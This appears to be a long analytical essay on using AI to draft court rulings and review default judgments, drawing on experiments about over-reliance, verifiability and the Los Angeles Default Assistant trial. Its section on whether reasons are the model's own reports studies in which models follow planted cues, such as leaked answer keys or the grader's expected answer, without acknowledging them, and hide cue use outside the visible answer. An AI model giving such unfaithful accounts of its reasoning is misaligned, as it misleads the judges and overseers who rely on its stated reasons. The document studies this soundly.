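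Both remedies could work in court. A judge can note her own view before she sees a score or a draft, and software can warn her that a case is unusual. The warning is harder to arrange in court than in the experiment, where the researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had invented them. A program can flag a defendant of 85 if its data include few people that age, but it cannot flag a fact it failed to detect.

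### Good reasons for a wrong answer

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. People could therefore improve just by agreeing with it more often. So the researchers picked questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

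On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88. These averages are similar, but on both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation helped slightly even when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes for themselves, and Bansal and colleagues think this may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

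The LSAT explanations are the closest to the reasons in a draft ruling. No software of the time could write good ones, so a researcher wrote a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone. When the AI chose the wrong option, participants read a competent argument for it. A judge is in the same position when an LLM drafts a ruling for the wrong party. One type of explanation also argued for the second-best option when the AI was unsure. Of the LSAT participants who saw this type, 63 percent called the AI useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

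In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with answers written by LLMs. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people adopted Theta's answer.

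| Theta's answer | Alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it for wrong ones. A draft ruling always contains reasons, so the useful comparison for a court is between the explanation alone and the explanation with sources. Adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six percentage points, but people still accepted roughly three out of four of them.

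These figures overstate over-reliance, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so many participants would have been wrong without Theta too. A more worrying result for courts is that explanations made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without explanation or sources, 65 percent of participants wrote one down, compared with 28 percent when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

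People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where sources were provided. Some treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 participants wrote that they had not followed Theta's answer when it had no sources. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but a judge who doesn't look up the authorities in a draft could trust it just as much if they were invented.

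People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of about 430 million. This evidence is limited, because it comes from only three questions and the researchers found the contradictions rather than assigning them at random. A judge can still look for contradictions in any draft without opening the file, but finding none doesn't show that the draft is right, since nine of the twelve wrong answers came with consistent explanations.

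### When checking is cheaper than deciding

Fok and Weld offer a simple account of these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For this purpose, it matters little whether the explanation accurately describes the AI's reasoning, although that may matter to an engineer who wants to repair the system.

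In their example, an AI says that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can trust it blindly or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, finding a solution to what computer scientists call an NP-complete problem may take extremely long, but checking a proposed one is quick.

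A little algebra shows when this pays for a judge. Suppose she needs time $s$ to decide a case alone and time $v$ to check a draft, and a share $a$ of the drafts is correct. If she checks every draft, notices every error and decides the faulty cases from scratch, she saves time on average when

$$v + (1-a)\,s < s, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad v < a\,s.$$

If a case takes her 30 minutes and 80 percent of the drafts are correct, the drafts save time only if she can check each one in less than 24 minutes. As in the debt case, highlighted words barely shorten the check, while a quotation with a page number may let her check a date in a minute.

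Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 tasks from published experiments. By their classification, the explanation let people verify the answer in five tasks, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others the explanation allowed no verification, and the team did not beat the better of the two. In the remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the team did beat the better of the two, but it also did so without explanations. The perfect match calls for some caution, because Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves when the results were already known, and "enables verification" leaves room for interpretation. A later study in a court setting, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), supports the theory. It found that law students reviewed debt cases faster and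 more accurately with recommendations that quoted the file.

Four of the 29 tasks concern pretrial detention or reoffending, and in none of them did the explanation help people verify the answer. It could hardly have done so, because the case file cannot show whether a defendant will later come to court.

A path drawn through the maze can prove that a way out exists. If that path crosses a wall, however, another may still be open, so no single path can prove that there is no way out. The missing receipt in the debt case poses the same difficulty. No quotation can confirm that the debtor made no further payment, so the judge has to search the whole file, and $v$ rises back towards $s$.

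### Questions with no answer to look up

Judges also decide questions on which two competent colleagues may disagree. In an invented case, a customer slips on a wet supermarket floor and sues. The draft ruling dismisses the claim because the shop took reasonable care. It cites a cleaning log showing that an employee mopped the entrance 20 minutes before the fall, a camera recording that confirms the time, and an earlier judgment that accepted a 30-minute interval.

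The judge can check all three in a few minutes. Even if they are correct, she still doesn't know whether the shop took reasonable care, because it was raining, the entrance was busy and another judge might have expected someone to mop every ten minutes. She can't settle that question by checking a document. Fok and Weld accept that some problems have no verifiable answer and treat verifiability as a matter of degree. So by their own account, their argument applies to the premises of this ruling but not to its conclusion.

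This still helps, because a judge who can confirm the facts quickly has more time for the part that needs her judgment. But three correct citations may make the fourth statement look confirmed too, and none of the experiments above tested for this.

Showing the judge the best argument for the other side might help. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by explaining the AI's two most likely answers instead of one. When the AI was unsure, participants who saw both explanations agreed with it less often, but the researchers found no significant gain in overall accuracy. This is only weak evidence against using an opposing argument in the supermarket case, because its purpose there would be to make the judge weigh the rain and the crowd herself, and a score for correct answers can't measure whether she did.

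Researchers can measure a draft's influence even where they cannot count errors. They could give half of a group of judges the draft that dismisses the claim and the other half an equally good draft that allows it. If the drafts had no influence, both halves would find for the customer about equally often. Nielsen and colleagues ran a partial version of this test when they asked their students whether the plaintiff should win. The AI summaries presented allegations as facts, for example that the defendant had discriminated against the plaintiff because of his race, but neither the summaries nor the highlighting significantly changed the students' ratings. This is mildly reassuring, but the summaries, unlike a draft ruling, did not recommend a result.

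None of these experiments gave practising judges AI drafts with planted errors. The people who saw wrong outputs were mostly online workers, who are a doubtful substitute for lawyers. Nielsen and colleagues first tried their complaints on such workers and gave up because the answers were too inaccurate for a meaningful experiment. Judges should be better at finding a mistake of law, and they have long practice in doubting a well-made argument. But the workers in Bansal's study had the advantage of learning after every question whether they had been right. A judge who signs a wrong draft may find out only if somebody appeals.

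## Whether the reasons in an AI-written draft are the model's own

The reasons in a draft ruling may not explain why the model reached its result. In the supermarket case, the cleaning log and the other grounds for dismissing the claim may all be sound and still have had little to do with why the model dismissed it. A judge can check the grounds, but she can't tell from the draft whether they are what led the model to its result.

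### How a result and its reasons come apart

An LLM predicts each fragment from the text before it, so the order of a draft matters. In some countries a judgment opens with the result. If the draft follows that form, the model has already written "claim dismissed" when it starts on the reasons, and the most probable continuation is text that supports a dismissal. That text could be much the same whether "dismissed" was the more probable word because of the cleaning log or because of the supermarket's better-written brief, the customer's foreign name or the failure of most such claims in the training data.

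Putting the reasons before the result helps somewhat, because the result then depends partly on text that the judge can read. But the whole file, including the customer's name, is still in the input when the model writes the result. The name may also have influenced the reasons, for example by making the model less likely to mention the rain.

Many current models also write a long working text before they answer. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess in writing whether the state had violated the right and to give a decision. With an expert's instructions in the prompt, the model used an average of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for hidden reasoning and fewer than 1,000 for the visible answer.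 OpenAI may return a short summary of the hidden reasoning, but the summary was empty in a fifth of these cases and in half of those without special instructions. A judge who used this model would read only the shorter text.

A judge can't count on the reasons in a draft to look strained when something else drove the result. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The step-by-step reasoning stayed highly similar, and only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer.

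### The hint test

Since nobody can read the cause off the text, researchers plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to that answer, count the case as influenced.
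4. Check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The result is a simple proportion:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all influenced cases}}.$$

Cases in which the model keeps its first answer don't count, because there is no influence to report.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a supposed expert's suggestion could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested six kinds of cue on two models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25 percent of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a judge should not treat length as a sign of faithfulness.

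Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. In the 10,276 cases where the cue influenced them, the models acknowledged it 69.7 percent of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rate depended heavily on the kind of cue and little on the size of the model.

| Cue | Influenced cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
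| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer the grading software expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two cues at the top have close counterparts in court. A drafting system's input may include its own earlier draft or the opinion of a well-known professor whom one party has hired.

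The exact rates are less certain than the table suggests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here and 39 percent in Anthropic's study, and Young thinks his more explicit cues partly explain the difference. The overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 percent under a second grading method. Even under that method, the models failed to acknowledge the cue in almost 1,800 cases.

All these rates describe the working text, which a judge may never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the working text and the visible answer separately for words connected with the cue. Such words appeared in the working text but not in the answer in 55.4 percent of the 10,506 cases where a model had followed the cue. None of 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained them. The true gap is probably smaller, because the search terms included common words such as "consistent" and "evaluation", which can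 appear by chance in a long text. A multiple-choice answer also leaves less room for reasons than a ruling does. Still, a person who read only the answers would have missed the cue's influence in most of these cases.

Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that their reasoning stayed informative about their use of cues that gave the answer only after a calculation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. The reasoning in a draft ruling is therefore likely to be more informative about deadlines and sums of money, which have to be calculated. A party's name, however, can influence the result without any calculation, so the model doesn't need to write anything about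 it.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a cue. *Would this change your answer?* cites work in which a model might answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y, and "yes" again when asked whether Y is greater than X, giving an argument each time. At least one of these arguments must be wrong, and neither explains the model's preference for "yes".

### What a Polish jury found under good prose

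Faithful reasons can still be bad. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. Good reasons don't guarantee a correct result either. In the study by Raina and colleagues, law students scored how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had reasoned, giving it an average of 4.27 out of 5 when its prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was incorrect. The model was right in 77 to 82 percent of cases, but always answering "violation" would have been right in 77 percent.

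In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read the facts of a case and have two hours to write a judgment. The models had the same time limit, and the researchers did not correct their work. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings. The exam's official jury of experts graded the full judgments. A pass requires 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The researchers also gave another model, GPT-4o, the criteria and the correct legal analysis and had it grade the judgments.

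| Model | Jury | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The jury gave all three models 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. GPT-4.1 cited irrelevant precedents and solved a legal problem that the facts did not raise. Claude cited articles that do not exist, the kind of error that has since appeared in real court rulings. Bielik, a small Polish model, dated its judgment before the appeal. Yet the texts by GPT-4.1 and Claude were so polished that even the jury at first got the impression that they were valid rulings.

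These readers caught the errors because they knew procurement law and had time to grade. A judge with forty drafts may know the law as well but lack the time. GPT-4o's scores suggest that she should not leave the careful reading to a second model either.

Claude's result was largely correct, but its reasons did not support it. The model may have reached the result through reasoning it did not write down, or it may have followed a bad argument that happened to lead to the right answer. The exam could not show which, and a court that compared only results would not have noticed the problem.

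All three models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer crude mistakes. GPT-5.4 invented no paragraph numbers when it referred to the facts, but it made subtler errors. In a case about printed material sent to a Turkish prisoner, it gave weight to a lower court's finding, which Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned. A judge who looked up the lower court's ruling would have found that the draft described it accurately.

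The part of the Polish system that checked whether an appeal met the formal requirements produced reasons that were faithful by design. An LLM extracted facts such as the filing date and the fee. Ordinary code then calculated the deadline and assembled the text from sentences the researchers had written in advance, so the result and the reasons came from the same values. In a test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 extracted about 98 percent of these values correctly. Such a program would suit the debt case, though someone would still have to find the second payment. It could not decide whether a supermarket took reasonable care, because nobody can write that question as a calculation.

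### Reasons built as legal arguments

Prajescu and Confalonieri propose a form of explanation for the questions that such a program cannot settle. They want legal software to give arguments that a party can attack, and they borrow a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin that divides an argument into six parts. Applied to the debt case, it might look like this:

- **Claim:** the lender sued too late.
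- **Qualifier:** almost certainly.
- **Premises:** the last payment was on 4 December 2018 and the lender filed on 10 January 2023.
- **Warrant:** a lender who waits more than four years after the last payment loses the claim.
- **Backing:** the statute on limitation periods.
- **Rebuttal:** unless the debtor made a later payment.

The rebuttal would have helped the judge more than the quotation from page 14 did, because she would have known to look for another payment. If a form has a space for exceptions, it is at least easy to notice when that space is left blank.

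Arguments can also attack one another. Prajescu and Confalonieri use the example of a driver who hits a child in the street. The dispute turns on five arguments:

- A: The driver is at fault.
- B: The child ran into the street unpredictably.
- C: The driver had enough time to stop.
- D: The driver reacted as well as he could.
- E: The driver was distracted.

Each argument from B onwards attacks the one before it, and D also attacks E. Software can now look for positions in which no argument attacks another and which counter every attack from outside. Two positions, $\{A, C, E\}$ for the child and $\{B, D\}$ for the driver, meet both conditions and cannot be enlarged without violating one of them.

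Prajescu and Confalonieri decide for the child because the child's side has the larger set of arguments. But both sets are acceptable under the usual definition, and counting arguments is a poor way to decide a case. The graph is more useful for showing the judge that the case depends on whether the driver was distracted. Prajescu and Confalonieri add that the driver has to prove he did all he could. If he can't, argument D fails and the child wins.

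A judge can follow this explanation and the parties can contest it, but it may still be unfaithful. Suppose an LLM collects the arguments and a program works out which ones survive. The graph faithfully records the program's step, but it doesn't show why the LLM chose these arguments. If the LLM leaves out E, D goes unanswered and the driver wins, and the graph looks just as orderly. Or the LLM might pick the winner first and fill in the six parts of the argument afterwards. Prajescu and Confalonieri expect the structure to improve a model's reasoning and make its errors easier to spot, but they present no experiment and leave testing in court to future work.

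### Looking inside the model

Some researchers study the numbers a model computes as it writes instead of the reasons it gives. They can train a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from these numbers. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues used probes in 2026 to show that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer contributes to it. A probe might therefore show that a model had settled on dismissal before it wrote the first reason, but it would not show why.

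A judge can't use probes on her own, because they require access to the model's internals, which the makers of closed models such as GPT-5.4 do not offer, and specialists to interpret the results. A court that ran an open-weight model could have its technical staff try, but the benefit is uncertain. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, help to explain the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The tools did not help, even when the model reasoned in writing before it answered.

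Other techniques are meant to extract the passages of a case that most influenced a prediction. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports that lawyers disagreed with passages that such techniques extracted for software that classifies the outcomes of human rights cases. The extraction may still have been faithful, because the software may have relied on passages that no lawyer would consider important.

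### Human judges have hidden motives too

A human judge's written reasons may not match what moved her either. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) lists several studies of such influences. Israeli parole boards ruled for about 65 percent of prisoners just after a meal break and for almost none just before the next one. In an experiment, rolling rigged dice changed the sentences participants proposed. In another study, favourable decisions fell by 6.55 percent when the temperature rose by 10 degrees Fahrenheit. The parole finding is disputed because the order of the hearings was not random, but few people would claim that judges always know their own motives.

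Courts tolerate this because a ruling stands if its grounds are sound, and the same standard could reasonably apply to a draft by an LLM. If the judge has tested the draft's reasons and found them sound, they are now her reasons, wherever they came from.

This reply is convincing when the law allows only one result. Once the judge in the debt case has found both payments and counted the years, she knows who should win. It no longer matters whether the model also counted the years or favoured the lender because of its name. Even a draft that accurately gave the model's reasons would not have helped her find the receipt on page 31.

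The reply is weaker when the law leaves a choice. Suttle and Lillis (2026) explain in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that either answer to a hard legal question may be defensible, so the law leaves the choice to the judge's own judgment. She has to listen to the parties' arguments without letting the better advocate decide the case. In the supermarket case, there are good reasons for both results. A judge who only checks whether the reasons are good would sign either draft, so whatever tipped the model towards one of them also decides who wins. To make the decision her own, she has to weigh the case for the customer as well, although the draft doesn't prompt her to.

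The cause of a ruling also matters legally when the law forbids that cause. A judge who rules against someone because of his ethnicity acts unlawfully even if her written grounds would support the ruling. A model used by a whole court system could bring the same prejudice into all of the system's cases, whereas one judge's prejudice affects only her own.

### Changing the name and running the draft again

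Liu shows how large a hidden influence could be. She gave five models the same employment discrimination case and changed only the prestige of the company being sued. Depending on the model, the average award against the prestigious company was between 1.6 and 3.1 times as high as the award against the less prestigious one. With ChatGPT 5 Instant, it rose from $12.5 million to $24.8 million. Studies of human decisions suggest a factor of about three, so prestige affected most of the models somewhat less than it affects people.

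The experiment was small, with ten answers per model and version, and one model's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Part of the difference may also be defensible, since prestigious companies are often rich and some kinds of damages can depend on wealth. Liu recorded the amounts but not the reasons, so her results do not show whether the models' explanations would have mentioned prestige as a factor.

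A court could run a similar test before it adopts a drafting system. In an invented example, it has the system draft rulings on 200 old negligence files, five times each with a local name for the claimant and five times each with a foreign one. If the claimant wins 480 of the 1,000 drafts with local names and 420 of the 1,000 with foreign names, some claimants probably lost because of the name. All 2,000 drafts might still give respectable reasons. A judge who receives one draft has nothing to compare it with, so she can't discover the pattern however carefully she reads.

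A court can test whether a name influenced an AI-written draft by changing the name on the file and running the case again. It can't do this with a human judge, who would remember the case. The test requires running the system many times, so the court has to secure access from the vendor, and it can detect only the influences that someone thought to vary.

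## Default judgments in Los Angeles: recommendations with citations to the file

A Stanford University team worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to build the Default Assistant, an AI system that the court may use, and tested both the software and the people who read its output. The system checks whether a creditor's papers meet the legal requirements for a default judgment, but it does not draft rulings. Stanford Impact Labs' *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice* describes a default judgment as "an automatic loss when a party fails to take any action".

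### Four minutes for 55 pages

The plaintiffs in the study are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid accounts from the original lenders and sue to collect them. According to Worledge and colleagues, defendants respond in only 6 percent of the debt collection cases filed at this court. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Study of Debt Collection Lawsuits in California Shows Reforms' Impact* (2023) reports that people who formally responded were 55 percent more likely to have their case dismissed, although people with a good defence are probably also more likely to respond. When nobody responds, only the court can notice that a claim is 37 days late, because there is no opposing lawyer to point it out.

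The court sends up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year to its staff for review. Worledge and colleagues estimate from the number of requests and the hours available that a research attorney spends an average of four minutes on each, verifying more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages. The Rhode Center, the Stanford institute that runs the project with the university's Legal Design Lab, still calls the court a national leader for having staff check these requests at all.

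To find out how much gets past this review, the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment:

- 4 percent had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late or missing evidence.
- 10 percent asked for more than the complaint allowed, so the court should have reduced the amount.
- 32 percent had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

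The third group consists of technical errors, and many of the debtors in those cases may have owed the money anyway. The first group is more serious. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the researchers found six with a major defect, and the court had rejected none of them on the grounds the audit covered.

The audit has its own margin of error. At least three law students annotated each case, and the majority answer became the correct one. On the balance owed, for example, two annotators agreed 92 percent of the time. Since most files are in order, they would have agreed in about 84 percent of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

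$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.84}{1 - 0.84} = 0.50.$$

By the usual labels that is moderate agreement, so some of the "errors" may be matters on which careful readers differ.

Reviewing 30,000 requests a year at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. The annotators averaged 14.1 minutes per case, which would raise the total to about 7,000 hours. Hiring two or three more lawyers is therefore a serious alternative to software. Worledge and colleagues accept that more reviewers would help, but note that the number of cases is rising and that debt buyers may use AI to file even more.

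### From a scanned page to a recommendation

The Default Assistant checks seven requirements, most of them from California's Civil Code:

- **Amount:** the plaintiff requests no more than the complaint asked for.
- **Agreement:** a contract or monthly statement shows that the defendant agreed to the debt.
- **Declaration:** someone who knows the business records has signed a statement under penalty of perjury.
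- **Balance:** sworn evidence supports the sum owed when the original lender wrote off the account.
- **Payment date:** sworn evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the plaintiff sued within four years of it.
- **Address:** sworn evidence supports the debtor's last known address.
- **Ownership:** sworn evidence supports every sale of the debt since the write-off.

The researchers broke these requirements down into smaller questions. A case that fails one question fails the whole requirement. For each question, the software works through the file as follows:

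1. Scanning software converts the PDF documents into text and preserves the layout of tables.
2. The system splits the text by page and stores each page with a set of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It retrieves the four or ten pages, depending on the requirement, that best match a search query the researchers wrote.
4. GPT-4.1, the LLM, extracts the quotes and tables that bear on the question.
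5. Ordinary code looks for each quote in the original file, tolerating small differences. It replaces the model's version with the file's own wording and discards any quote it cannot find.
6. Only then does the model write "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the surviving passages.

In one example from the study, a reviewer checks whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. She sees the recommendation "Satisfied", a sentence that puts the date at 4 December 2022, and the matching quote from page 2 of the complaint. She can open that page with the passage highlighted, and then records her own answer. The quote proves only that the plaintiff alleged this date, not that the debtor paid on it. A separate question covers the sworn evidence.

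The fifth step protects against invented quotations, since a sentence that is not in the file never reaches the model's final prompt. But if the scanning software misreads 2018 as 2019, the quote may match the faulty text, and the reviewer will notice only if she checks the original page. A genuine quote may also come from the wrong account or support a wrong conclusion.

The third step can miss relevant pages. In the invented debt case, the model would see the receipt on page 31 only if that page were among the four or ten that the system retrieves. Worledge and colleagues report that the search rarely missed relevant pages, but they checked this on the 20 cases they used for development.

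### Why the designers chose evidence

The team could have shown reviewers which words influenced the model, or the model's full reasoning. It decided against both because earlier experiments had found that such explanations make people accept more wrong answers and that a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. It chose quotations instead, following Fok and Weld's argument about verification. Lawyers are also used to quotations, since briefs and judgments have to cite their sources.

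The Default Assistant selects its passages first and writes from them, whereas many systems write an answer and then look for sources that fit it. Earlier research that Worledge and colleagues cite found fewer unsupported claims when passages were selected first. This method does not make the explanation faithful, but the reviewer only needs to know whether the quoted passage meets the requirement.

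### The trial with law students

Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour trial. They first had 80 minutes of training, which the researchers had designed with one of the court's research attorneys. The researchers then split them at random into two rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, on a website that listed the requirements and linked to the files. Students in one room also saw the assistant's recommendations and citations. If time ran out, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, so a slow reviewer could accept a defect without checking for it.

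The results come from 204 case reviews in each group. On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9 percent less time on each requirement. They took a little over four minutes per case, compared with just under six for students without it. Confidence rose by 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, which is not statistically significant. The small change is reassuring because explanations raised confidence far more than accuracy in Hong and Roth's experiment.

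| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment date | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students' gain in accuracy on individual requirements is statistically significant only in the first three rows. Those rows cover facts that a reviewer has to find in many pages of evidence, which is where a page number should help most.

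The evidence that the citations caused the improvement is weaker than the researchers' reasoning suggests, because the study had no third group that saw the recommendations without citations. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, so students could have improved just by copying it, as people did in the older studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that they did some checking, but these differences are not statistically significant.

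### Which errors disappeared

A reviewer can accept a defective case, which hurts the debtor, or reject a case that is in order, which delays the plaintiff and costs them money. Recall is the share of defective cases that reviewers reject. Precision is the share of rejected cases that are actually defective.

| Requirement | Defects | Recall alone | Recall with assistant | Precision alone | Precision with assistant |
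|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment date | 32 | 91% | 97% | 41% | 57% |
| Address | 19 | 68% | 63% | 34% | 57% |
| Amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 46% | 49% |
| Balance | 14 | 79% | 86% | 30% | 57% |
| Ownership | 6 | 50% | 50% | 12% | 21% |

No case had a defect in the agreement or the declaration. Recall fell for defects in the address but did not change for defects in ownership, where students in both groups missed three of six.

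The published rates correspond to about 167 errors by students working alone and about 91 by students with the assistant. Wrongful rejections fell from about 145 to 77 and missed defects from 22 to 14, so roughly nine tenths of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid claims. This is probably because students working alone rejected cases when they overlooked evidence, such as the address on page 40, and the assistant showed them the page it was on.

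That benefit is real, but the court has a greater need for help catching defective requests. Its staff rejected none of the six seriously defective requests in the audit sample, whereas the students tended to reject too many requests from the start. Worledge and colleagues suspect that the assistant would do more for reviewers who initially rejected fewer requests. This is plausible, but the trial could not test it.

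Six of the eight additional defects that students caught with the assistant concerned the amount. Unaided students caught 11 of the 18 excessive requests, and students with the assistant caught 17. Accuracy on this requirement barely changed, because they also rejected about five more valid requests. Judged by accuracy alone, the assistant made almost no difference here, although it would have spared several debtors an inflated judgment. Checking the amount means comparing figures in two documents, and the assistant can quote both.

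Worledge and colleagues describe the change in recall for the amount as a matter of "one or two cases", which does not fit their own rates. Several students reviewed some of the cases, so the six extra catches may involve fewer than six files. The other changes in recall are smaller. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, an earlier draft of the study by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues with a slightly larger set of cases, reported that recall for the balance fell from 82 to 76 percent. In the later version it rose from 79 to 86. The result changed direction when a few files dropped out, so it is too unstable to base a decision on.

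The most serious defects are also the rarest. Students with the assistant rejected nine of the 11 cases with a major defect, and students without it rejected eight. Both groups did far better than the court had, and both had training, a checklist and up to ten minutes. The court has no standard checklist of this kind, but it could introduce one now without any AI. On this evidence, the checklist and the extra time might catch more of the worst cases than the software does.

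Such details are easily lost in a summary. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) states that AI-supported review can reduce errors by 53 percent and time by 33 percent. In the earlier draft, the first figure was the significant result for the balance and the second was the significant result for the payment date. Across all requirements, that draft's figures imply about 42 percent fewer errors and 26 percent less time. A court administrator who read only the summary would also not learn that most of the avoided errors were rejections of valid claims.

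### When the recommendation was wrong

On its own, the assistant got about 106 of the 1,428 requirement-level answers wrong, or 7 percent. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these mistakes. To measure over-reliance, they counted the cases where a student with the assistant accepted a wrong recommendation and a student without it had decided correctly. They found a few such cases per requirement, and across the requirements students tended to rely too much on wrong recommendations. The gains from following correct recommendations were larger than these losses.

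This is one of the few studies in a court setting to count over-reliance. A student who has already reviewed a file can't review it afresh, so the study had to use one student's answer as a stand-in for what another would have decided alone. Some of the apparent over-reliance may therefore be an ordinary difference between two students.

Students also rejected some correct recommendations. If they corrected more than half of the assistant's 106 mistakes, at most 52 of their 91 errors came from accepting a wrong recommendation, and at least 39 came from rejecting a correct one. The assistant alone got the amount right 93 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the students who used it. A court that trained its staff only to distrust the software might gain little.

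The researchers also checked whether the defendant's name affected the assistant's accuracy. They replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that Americans associate with different races and genders, and ran each case eight times. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. The facts at issue leave less room for prejudice than the question of whether a supermarket took reasonable care. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If the assistant missed five defects for one group and wrongly flagged five valid cases for another, its accuracy would be the same for both, but only defendants in the first group would lose money.

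### Catching a mistake without knowing its cause

Suppose a student sees the recommendation "Satisfied" for the payment date, opens the cited page and finds that the date belongs to another account. She correctly marks the requirement as not satisfied, but she still doesn't know whether the search failed to retrieve the correct page, the scanning software garbled it or the model confused two account numbers. Knowing the cause wouldn't change her answer in this case, but it might help her with the next one. If she knew that long files cause retrieval failures, for example, she would search long files herself. The trial measured correct answers and did not ask students to predict where the assistant would fail, so it provides good evidence about catching errors but almost none about understanding the system.

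In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, Schwartz (2026), writing as a judge, sets a higher standard than the trial did. She wants a court to be able to see what such a tool reviewed, which rule it applied and why it flagged an issue or failed to. The Default Assistant meets much of this standard because it ties each recommendation to a requirement and a passage. Failures to flag an issue are harder to explain, because a reviewer sees the passages the model cited but not the pages the search passed over. Schwartz also warns that a mistake in a court-wide tool can recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake, so knowing the cause is more valuable to the court than to any single reviewer.

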